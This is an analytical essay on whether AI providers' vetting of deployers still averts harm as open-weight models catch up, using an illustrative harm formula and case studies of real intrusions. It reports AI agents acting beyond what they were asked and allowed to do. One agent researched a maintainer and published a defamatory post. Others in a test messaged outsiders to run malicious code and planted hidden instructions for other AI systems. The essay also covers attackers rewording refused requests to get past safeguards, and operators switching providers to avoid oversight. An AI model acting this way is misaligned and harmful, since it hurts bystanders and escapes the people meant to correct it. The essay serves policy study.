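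In break-ins, a skilled operator can make up for some of what the model lacks. Lawfare reported in mid-2026 that attackers couldn't simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but that these models were speeding up the work of experts. It also cited an OALABS Research report on a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Both models are closed, but the open-weight GLM-5.2 has matched each of them in tests, so a similarly skilled hacker could probably now do much of the same work with an open-weight model. An agent working alone would also have to supply the hacker's judgement.

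### What happened to the matplotlib maintainer?

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The agent later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

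The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment in fixing scientific software. They had told the agent to schedule its own work and blog about it. When it reported a comment from another developer, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but Shambaugh found nothing in it resembling a conventional jailbreak.

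Nobody can confirm the operator's account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote the post while pretending to be an AI. This was therefore probably a case of harm without a malicious operator.

This case doesn't show what open-weight models in particular can do, because the operator didn't name the models used. The operator switched between several models from different providers so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. But the attack took only research, writing and publishing, and the post of about 1,100 words damaged someone even though it included invented details. An unreliable model may even do more harm in this kind of attack.

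The agent was limited to an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. But it could publish whatever it wrote without approval, so other people had no comparable protection.

A test by AISI in July 2026 shows how much further a stronger model can go. AISI gave agents running on Claude Mythos 5, a closed model, a cybersecurity task that involved carrying out an attack. Some went beyond the task's scope even when they had a valid way to solve it, according to SecurityBrief UK. They sent real people messages and files meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. The assignment was less innocent than fixing bugs, but nobody had asked the agents to involve outsiders. METR's assessment is somewhat reassuring about the most extreme possibility, since it knew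 of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

### What if no provider can switch the agent off?

When a provider closes an account, any agent that depends on it stops at its next step because it can no longer call the model. Security monitoring caught the agents in AISI's test by detecting unusual data transfers. In the matplotlib case, the victim, Shambaugh, raised the alarm, and he observed that no central actor could shut such agents down. A provider that recognised traffic from the agent, MJ Rathbun, could have refused to serve it, but the operator already had accounts with other providers. If the agent had run entirely on a self-hosted model, no provider could have cut it off.

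The deployer can still turn off the machine, but one who has left an agent unsupervised may be slow to notice a problem or may not want to stop the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the post and kept the agent running for six more days. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, the agent stopped being active on GitHub, the site where it had been submitting code.

This delay can outweigh a difference in capability. Suppose a weaker agent does half as much harm per day as a stronger one. If a provider stops the stronger agent after a day and the weaker one runs for six, the weaker agent does three times as much harm. The comparison holds only for harms that accumulate steadily, such as spam or harassment. Five extra days help an agent much less if it cannot get past the first defended machine.

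A deployer could also lose the ability to shut the agent down if it copied itself to computers the deployer doesn't control. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a 2024 analysis by METR, authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden computer clusters run by agents with expert-level hacking skills. METR's researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent. The agents would have to keep that many chips, enough to fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, running without attracting attention.

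## How does the capability gap change the value of vetting?

A provider that refuses a harmful deployer prevents whatever that deployer would have done with the closed model. Some refused deployers then switch to an open-weight model and do harm with that instead. Let *Hc* be the expected harm on the closed model, *Ho* the expected harm on the best open-weight model, and *s* the chance that the refused deployer switches. The harm averted by one refusal is then

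*V* = *Hc* − *s* × *Ho*.

The values of *Hc*, *Ho* and *s* below are illustrative, not estimates, and harm is in arbitrary units. Suppose a deployer would do 100 units of harm on the closed model (*Hc*) and 80 on the open one (*Ho*), and has an even chance of switching if refused (*s*). Refusing the deployer averts 60 units on average. If the open model were as good as the closed one, a refusal would avert 50. If the models were equally good and nine in ten refused deployers switched, it would avert only 10.

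The same formula can be written as

*V* = (*Hc* − *Ho*) + (1 − *s*) × *Ho*.

The first part comes from the capability gap, and a refusal averts it even if the deployer is certain to switch. The second part comes from anything that keeps a refused deployer from switching, such as the price of hardware, lack of skill or loss of interest.

| Illustration | *Hc* | *Ho* | *s* | From the gap | From friction | *V* |
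|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some gap, half switch | 100 | 80 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Some gap, most switch | 100 | 80 | 0.9 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| No gap, half switch | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| No gap, most switch | 100 | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Open model can't do the task | 100 | 0 | any | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If half of the refused deployers give up, vetting loses little value when the capability gap closes, but if most of them switch to open-weight models, the gap accounts for most of vetting's remaining value.

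The chance of switching differs a lot between deployers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models release decisions mathematically, starting from the observation that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. A state agency or an organised criminal group might steal weights, distill a closed model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. An opportunist has few of these routes. If *s* is 0.9 for a criminal group and 0.2 for an opportunist, and *Ho* is 80% of *Hc* for both, refusing the group averts 28% of the harm it would have done and refusing the opportunist averts 84%. Refusing the group may still matter more, since 28% of a large harm can exceed 84% of a small one.

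Switching also takes time, which the formula ignores. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes similar delays after police action against cybercrime services. Police disrupted one malware service in May 2024, and it was back by October. But when they took down another in November 2025, its customers had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around a replacement. If a refused deployer loses two of its twelve planned months of operation, *Ho* falls from 80 to about 67, and *V* rises from 60 to 67. The delay is probably shorter for an agent whose software can change models with one setting.

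*V* can also be negative, because nobody outside can stop a self-hosted agent. In the earlier example, a provider stopped the stronger agent after one day, while the weaker one did half as much harm per day for six days. If *Hc* is 100, *Ho* is 300, so if more than a third of such deployers switch when refused, refusing them increases total harm. But if the provider wouldn't have noticed the stronger agent, it would have done 600 units of harm on the closed model, and refusing it averts 450 when *s* = 0.5. A provider with poor monitoring therefore has more reason to be strict about admission than one that would soon catch an unbounded agent.

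### When the open-weight model can't do the task

If no open-weight model can do what the deployer wants, *Ho* is zero and a refusal averts all the harm, however willing the deployer is to switch. Building exploits was close to this case in June 2026. GLM-5.2 never succeeded in Anthropic's exploitation trials, but GLM-5.3, which was available to download by the end of August, succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. If harm were proportional to these success rates and half of refused deployers switched, *V* would have fallen from 100 to 67 with one release. The Donweb blog's *GLM-5.3* instead reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, which would put *V* at 55. Real harm also depends on the target and the attacker, so these figures show only how abruptly *V* can drop when an open-weight model becomes able to do a task.

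Open-weight models cross such thresholds partly because training keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect, both of which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described for training data. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first in the biggest spenders' models and then spread. Publishing a model's weights speeds up this spread, because others can use the model without paying to train it.

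Because closed models keep improving, a provider will always have new abilities to vet, but that doesn't restore the value of vetting for old ones. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates frontier targets, which concern the best models at any time, from fixed-capability targets, which concern a particular level of ability. Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs a model good enough to do it, and once such a model is public, it stays public.

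Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land has enough in the soil. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, treaties and even military confrontation. Those limits were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is physically scarce, whereas weights are files that anyone can copy.

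Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a time when everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. This may well be right about where things end up, but a temporary barrier can still avert a lot of harm. Suppose a provider refuses one harmful deployer a month for a year, starting when a closed model first makes a new kind of attack possible. Each would have done 100 units of harm, and open-weight models are useless for the attack until they match the closed model completely:

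| Lag | Harm averted in the year if half switch | Harm averted in the year if 90% switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 120 |
| 4 months | 800 | 480 |
| 10 months | 1,100 | 1,020 |

If open-weight models lag by four months, a year of refusals is worth a third more when half of the refused deployers switch to them, and four times as much when 90% do. Once the open-weight models catch up, refusals stop only the deployers who are put off by the effort of switching.

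For some harms, the capability gap was never large. Pilz and colleagues point out that many applications have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little, and that followers catch up as the leaders approach it. Spam is probably near its ceiling already, so refusing a spammer works almost entirely to the extent that the spammer doesn't bother to switch to an open-weight model. Intrusion into a defended network is much further from its ceiling.

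### How much can defenders do before open models catch up?

The lag also gives people time to prepare. AISI calls it a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the most capable closed systems can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Toner's term, "adaptation buffer", covers more people and more kinds of work. Officials could teach the operators of power grids and water systems about the attacks to expect, or plan how the economy would recover from a major one. Against biological threats, they could screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the general aim "societal adaptation", which means reducing the harm a capability causes once it has spread to a given extent.

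For a simple illustration, suppose defenders fix about 15% of the remaining weaknesses each month. After *t* months they have fixed a share of

1 − e^(−*t*/6).

If open-weight models lag by 10 months, defenders can fix 81% of weaknesses before those models arrive. With a lag of 7 months they can fix 69%, and with 4 months, 49%. These lags span the range that AISI measured between 2025 and mid-2026. When the lag shrinks from 10 months to 4, the share of weaknesses still open rises from 19% to 51%, so attackers have almost three times as many to use.

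The share of weaknesses that defenders can fix depends on the lag divided by the average number of months a weakness survives, which is the 6 in the formula. If defenders worked twice as fast, that average would fall to three months, and a four-month lag would let them fix 74% of weaknesses, more than they would fix in seven months at the old speed.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to slow the spread of a capability modestly, as developers already do when they keep their newest models private. The other is to recognise earlier that a capability is coming, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with dangerous biology. If such tests gave defenders three months' notice before a closed model had the ability, a four-month lag would give them seven months to prepare. Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, and someone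 could end the buffer without any new release by finding a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

The buffer also depends on vetting, because the lag gives defenders no time if attackers can sign up for the closed model. *V* may therefore understate the damage from admitting one capable attacker during those months, since it includes only the harm that attacker does itself, not the harm from flaws or methods it might pass on to others.

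### Do defenders get the head start?

Some defenders used it well. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's results are the most detailed. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's account that Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one version of the browser, and that an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in a version soon after. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

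This could change the balance between attackers and defenders as well as the number of bugs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers have long had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders could never find them all. Browser makers settled for making attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. If finding flaws becomes cheap for everyone, defenders might eventually find and fix them until few are left.

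*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and exploit it. The defender's results depended most on how quickly it could write and test patches. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender ended up hardly better off. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was still using Opus 4.6, the frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's losses fell by more than a quarter. This supports the idea that defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, and much less when both sides' models improve.

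Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best period of exclusive access for Mythos Preview would be 168 days when two flaws are at stake, or 84 days with one. The actual period before GLM-5.3 was between these, at four to five months. This agreement is weak evidence, because the estimates of what each model can do came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. Letting defenders go first was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the runs that varied those estimates, which supports giving defenders early access more than it supports a particular number of days. Their model also assumes that the developer decides when attackers get access, which is no longer true once a rival publishes comparable weights.

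Commey's model allows for this by treating the attacker's substitute as something that can arrive at any moment. If defenders finish their work at an average rate *μ* and the attacker finds a substitute at an average rate *λ*, the chance that defenders finish first is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*),

provided that the developer doesn't plan to release the model itself. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and the attacker needs three months. Defenders then win the race only one time in nine, even if the official head start lasts for ever.

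The same formula can replace the fixed lags used above. If a weakness survives six months on average, and open-weight models arrive at an unpredictable time that averages 10 months, defenders can expect to fix 63% of weaknesses before the models arrive, compared with 81% under a fixed 10-month lag. The share is lower because an early arrival reduces it by more than an equally late arrival raises it.

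Many defenders also can't use the gated models. The Glasswing partners number in the low hundreds, and the higher cyber tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI admit only organisations. A hospital benefits indirectly when Microsoft repairs Windows, if it installs the update, but nobody may be checking the old software that runs its scanners. Suppose gated programmes reach the makers of 60% of the vulnerable software, and the rest goes unrepaired until open-weight models arrive:

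| Lag | Everyone covered, fixed lag | Everyone covered, unpredictable lag | 60% covered, fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 81% fixed | 63% | 49% |
| 7 months | 69% fixed | 54% | 41% |
| 4 months | 49% fixed | 40% | 29% |

In this illustration, a ten-month lag with 60% coverage protects no more software than a four-month lag with full coverage, so admitting more defenders could protect as much software as extending the lag by six months.

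Restricting a model can even set defenders back more than attackers. If attackers need six months on average to find a substitute and excluded defenders need two years, after one year 86% of the attackers will have one, but only 39% of the defenders will. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish their weights, because publishing also helps opportunists, who might never have found a substitute, and it can't be undone. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. Those shares changed greatly with the range of assumptions, so they are a poor guide to what any developer should do.

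Developers of open-weight models can give defenders a head start too. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. At the pace assumed here, defenders would fix about 7% of weaknesses in those two weeks. In a post about the year left to fix security, a developer who writes as jyn says Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak did a lot of good beforehand, but warns that almost anyone with some savings can now run a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, day and night.

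### What does the Firefox experiment show?

Firefox is a useful test of what a head start achieves because it had one of the best-documented head starts of any program. In an experiment on the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users, Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack used only information that was public at the time, cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days. Preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000. About the same amount spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack, though the researchers don't consider that strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

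No provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked any of this work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and a real attacker could do the same. For this task, there was almost no barrier to access, even though the companies running the model could have vetted the customer.

Mozilla's earlier repairs may still have made Firefox much safer than it would have been. But the calculation above leaves out the new flaws that programmers introduce as they add code. If new weaknesses equal to 3% of the original number appear each month, and defenders fix them at the same pace as before, the number left open can never fall below 18% of the original. After ten months it is 33% instead of 19%. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers while some people's browsers don't have the update yet.

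The lag did give browser makers some warning that patch gaps were becoming more dangerous before an open-weight model could exploit them reliably. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and that its public models could also build some with their safeguards off. Firefox and Chrome have adapted by shipping updates every week, but a week is still much longer than the two days, at most, that GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

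### Is this the same as marginal risk?

Researchers who debate whether to publish weights use similar reasoning. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step framework for analysing this risk, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, examines existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to the research available at the time on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk.

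*V* is the same comparison applied to a provider's refusal, and the two quantities are connected through *Ho*. Suppose a new open-weight model raises *Ho* from 60 to 80. With *s* at 0.5, each refusal by any closed provider now prevents 60 units of harm instead of 70. If an equally capable open-weight model was already available, *Ho* doesn't change, and the new release doesn't reduce the value of vetting.

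Both calculations depend on the choice of baseline, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a shared baseline is often difficult to establish. A developer who compares each model only with the best existing open-weight model can miss a large cumulative change. If five successive releases raise *Ho* from 0 to 100 in equal steps, each lowers *V* by only 10 units at *s* = 0.5, but together they halve the value of vetting.

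The baseline can also change after a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available, but argues that a comparison on the day of release doesn't show how much harm the model could do later. Users can weaken its safeguards by training it further, and better reasoning makes an easily jailbroken model more useful for misuse. The framework proposes explicit triggers for evaluating what has changed. A provider's estimate of *Ho* can likewise be out of date within weeks.

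### What does a provider lose by refusing?

A provider that refuses a suspicious deployer can lose information, because if the deployer moves to a self-hosted model, nobody outside sees how it uses that model. While the deployer remains a customer, the provider can see what it attempts, learn which safeguards fail and perhaps warn the targets. AISI lists the ability to detect misuse and improve safeguards over time among the advantages of closed models.

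Suppose this information would prevent 15 units of harm to other people. The net value of a refusal then falls from 60 to 45 in the first illustration, and from 10 to −5 when there is no gap and most deployers switch. So as open-weight models improve, a provider has more reason to give a doubtful customer limited access and watch them closely. But the provider could hardly justify letting a serious attack go ahead in order to learn from it.

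In practice, monitoring may not reveal much. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 ran more than 1,000 sessions. According to Uren, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker reworded the request and stressed that the work was authorised. Investigators identified the hacker from files left on a compromised server. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate security work without knowing the user's intent. This is a good argument for checking who customers are, but a weaker argument for expecting to get intelligence by monitoring their traffic.

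Safeguards have improved since those models came out. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic ran these tests, which compared its own models with a competitor's. If the result holds for real attackers, *Hc* is lower than a closed model's raw ability suggests, because the model would refuse part of the work even without admission checks. The checks would therefore prevent less harm.

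Providers also refuse honest customers by mistake. Suppose 99 of every 100 refused deployers are honest, and each loses a benefit worth 1 unit. If 90% of them switch to an open-weight model that is 80% as useful, they lose about 28 units in total, while refusing the one harmful deployer averts 60 units of harm. If the gap closes, the honest deployers lose only about 10 units, because those who switch lose nothing. But the open-weight model is then just as good for the harmful deployer too, and if that deployer is also 90% likely to switch, refusing it averts only 10 units. A smaller gap therefore reduces both the good and the damage that strict vetting does, and whether refusals remain worthwhile depends on which group finds it easier to switch.

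### Why can't one lag stand for every harm?

AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities, and Epoch AI has found different lags for general ability, hacking and furniture assembly. Biology could differ even more. Zhang cites tests that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting needed for dangerous biological work, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other open-weight models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

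Open-weight and closed models scored almost the same on that test, at a time when Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind in general ability. One test can't establish that the models were equally dangerous, and scores so close to the experts' may hide differences on harder work. If they were equally dangerous, though, a provider's refusal to help someone with a pathogen could hinder them only through the inconvenience of switching to an open-weight model, however far ahead the provider's model was at hacking.

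Preparation is also slower in biology, because defenders can't patch the human body the way they patch software. If closing a weakness took 36 months on average, as it might with new vaccines or better ventilation, a four-month lag would let defenders close 11% of weaknesses and a ten-month lag only 24%. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that defenders couldn't protect themselves even with better models. They recommend that governments watch for the first signs of such capabilities and prepare ways to restrict their spread.

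## Have attackers moved to open-weight models?

Attackers certainly use open-weight models. In autumn 2026, investigators found them in use during break-ins at South Korean banks and several countries' foreign ministries. It is much less certain that provider vetting drove attackers to these models, and there is little evidence that they ran the models on their own machines.

### What would show displacement?

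A refusal or ban displaces an attacker if they then do the same work with a model the provider doesn't control. Showing this requires a record of the refusal or ban, reason to think the same person later used an open-weight model, and signs that the work was similar. The order matters because a ban from OpenAI doesn't displace someone who already preferred DeepSeek. Evidence of motive, such as a message complaining about refusals, would also help.

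An attack that merely uses an open-weight model doesn't meet this standard, because the attacker could have chosen it for other reasons. DeepSeek's models cost far less than Claude, for example, and an attacker in China may find a Chinese model easier to pay for.

Who runs the model also matters. An attacker who moves from OpenAI's API to DeepSeek's has only changed providers, and still faces whatever vetting DeepSeek does.

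This standard will miss some real displacement, because someone who expects a refusal may never try a closed model and so never be refused. Estimating *s*, the chance that a refused deployer switches, also requires a count of those who gave up as well as those who switched.

The table applies the standard to six recent cases:

| Case | Open-weight model | Known refusal or ban | Who ran the model |
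|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Zhuhai, China | DeepSeek | OpenAI refused requests and disabled a linked account | DeepSeek |
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 | None known | Probably a provider behind a reseller, for DeepSeek; unclear for GLM-5.3 |
| Vapor Panda, a group linked to China | DeepSeek | None known | Unclear |
| Campaign in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None known | Unclear |
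| Kimsuky, a group linked to North Korea | Unnamed local models | None known | The group itself, at least in experiments |
| JadePuffer ransomware | Unclear | None known | Unclear |

### The hacker whose account OpenAI disabled

The Zhuhai case is the closest example of an attacker moving to an open-weight model. In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that let the model use a command line and take orders through Telegram. In a session on 7 May, the agent searched for vulnerable systems, abandoned one product as a poor target, researched others and tried to break into the most promising. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the hacker after the initial task.

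All of these automated attempts failed because the targets' settings happened to block them. The hacker, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. Unit 42 thinks the agent came close to succeeding and would have got into targets with weaker settings.

The evidence of a refusal comes from OpenAI, which told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. OpenAI also said that, after continued attempts, it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. It disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings, so its own monitoring had caught the account.

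There is no similar evidence about Anthropic. The hacker had set up Claude Code, but its history held only ten entries, which were tests of the connection and model and a request to install some software. Unit 42 doesn't report that Claude refused anything.

Unit 42 concludes that the Western providers' controls "likely" made their models less useful for autonomous attacks and led the hacker to choose the most permissive model. This is plausible, but Unit 42 doesn't date the refusals or the ban, so the hacker may have chosen DeepSeek before either happened. The hacker also ran a news service about software flaws that used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, which suggests they knew the model well. They had set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax too, which looks more like comparing models than searching for a replacement.

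Even if the refusals did cause the switch, the hacker still depended on a provider. They used DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have monitored the requests and closed the account. The hacker could have done the same thing if DeepSeek had kept its weights private and run the same permissive service, so the case is better evidence that providers differ in strictness than that open weights defeat vetting.

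A closed model may also have contributed more to the damage than DeepSeek did. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders in which they developed exploits, and Unit 42 calls the correlation between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". But it found no chat logs, so it couldn't confirm that the hacker had used Codex for this work. The automated attacks run with the open-weight model did almost no harm (*Ho* in the earlier formula was close to zero), while the harm from the closed model is unknown.

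### Who ran the models in the South Korean bank attacks?

From late September to early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial companies. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that regulators confirmed hacking incidents at 16 firms, which exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people. The same attacker may not be responsible for all of these incidents. The American security company CrowdStrike, which traced the attacker's servers, said in early October that the number of organisations affected was still unconfirmed.

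CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) connects the campaign to ARTEX, an open-source agent made in China for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX has no built-in model and works with whichever one the user connects. Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's copy ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI, in Claude Code sessions.

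The attacker probably used DeepSeek through a company that resells API access rather than running the model's weights. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker "likely accessed" the model this way. It isn't clear how the attacker accessed GLM-5.3, but self-hosting seems unlikely because a model of that size needs an expensive server and the attacker had no specific plan for making money from the stolen data.

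Buying model access through a reseller can weaken vetting almost as much as self-hosting. The company that runs the model may see only the reseller's account, which mixes many people's requests, and it can't close that account without cutting off everyone who uses it. But it can still scan the requests.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a provider had refused or banned the attacker beforehand. The case is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but not that vetting led this attacker to use one.

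It isn't clear that Anthropic served the attacker at all. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story, names Claude as one of the models and says the attacker asked it where criminals usually sell Korean data. But Claude Code can run on other companies' models, and at least some of these sessions used GLM-5.3 or Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny points out that the published findings don't identify the model used in the others. If none of the sessions ran on Claude, Anthropic's safeguards could not have blocked the attacker's requests.

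Adam Meyers, whose team at CrowdStrike investigated the attacks, thinks AI made up for the attacker's lack of skill. When Moon asked what AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." But he also blamed poor security. The attacker got into several firms through supporting systems that employees or loan brokers used, not the core banking systems.

Closed models' lead over open-weight ones probably made little difference against targets like these banks. The attacker had access to GLM-5.3, which comes close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, but used DeepSeek's lighter Flash model for most of the work. A provider that refused such an attacker would protect the banks only if the attacker then gave up, because the lighter model was good enough.

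After the attacks, ARTEX's developer stopped publishing and updating the code. According to Bot Mutiny, versions that other people made from it are still available in English and Korean. Withdrawing agent software, like withdrawing a model's weights, doesn't remove the copies other people already have.

### Has any group run its own model?

The best evidence of self-hosting concerns Kimsuky. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several indications that the group had "used and experimented with" AI tools including local language models, which run on the user's own machines, and Cursor, a commercial coding tool. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the stronger claim that the group deployed local tools to automate attacks, analyse stolen data and improve phishing.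 Genians' wording is safer to rely on, and it does not specify how much the local models contributed to any attack.

Kimsuky isn't known to have met a refusal before it used local models, and it had another good reason to try them. Anyone who steals documents will want to keep them off an AI company's servers, much as lawful firms self-host to protect their data. Sorting stolen files also doesn't require a leading model, so a small one on a single graphics card might be enough.

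Vapor Panda operated on a much larger scale. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the group using ARTEX, DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" to attack important targets. That wording suggests the group bought access to both models, although DeepSeek's weights are also free to download.

According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations, and a single server directed attacks on entities in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. CrowdStrike reported extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries. Neither CrowdStrike nor the press report cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

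Unit 42 published two more reports tagged "DeepSeek", on 21 October and 12 November. One is about a cybercriminal who used AI to plan and carry out several kinds of crime. The other describes attackers who used an open-source agent to break into semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations autonomously. The Zhuhai hacker's agent had failed to do this in May. If the attackers' agent used DeepSeek's model, *Ho* rose considerably in six months.

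Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November, according to CyberScoop. It found attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The rise began shortly after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, but tools such as ARTEX were spreading at around the same time, so it is hard to say how much the new model contributed. Because resold access lets a banned customer keep using a closed model, a ban may send an attacker to a reseller instead of to open weights.

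JadePuffer is harder to classify because the cloud security company Sysdig, which described the attack in July 2026, refers in its summary only to "a large language model". The attack therefore isn't evidence for or against a move to open weights. Sysdig called it the first documented case in which a language model ran an entire ransomware operation. Another security company, Expel, is more sceptical. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), it points out that a human still directed the model, and that this person was apparently unskilled, having kept no decryption keys and given no bitcoin address for the ransom.

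### Why do some attackers still use closed models?

Many attackers still use services that might detect and ban them, which suggests that open-weight models are not complete substitutes. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage operation, linked to China, in which the attackers used Claude to automate large parts of a hacking campaign. They targeted government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and breached a small number of them (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and influence operations.

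The espionage case is the more informative of the two because a state-linked group can probably afford to host the best open-weight models. The group used Claude anyway, which suggests it thought the better model or the convenience of a ready-made service was worth the risk of discovery.

However, this evidence is getting old, and open-weight models have come closer to closed models at hacking since 2025. Anthropic's later cases end in August 2026, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so they can't show whether attackers still preferred closed models once they could download it.

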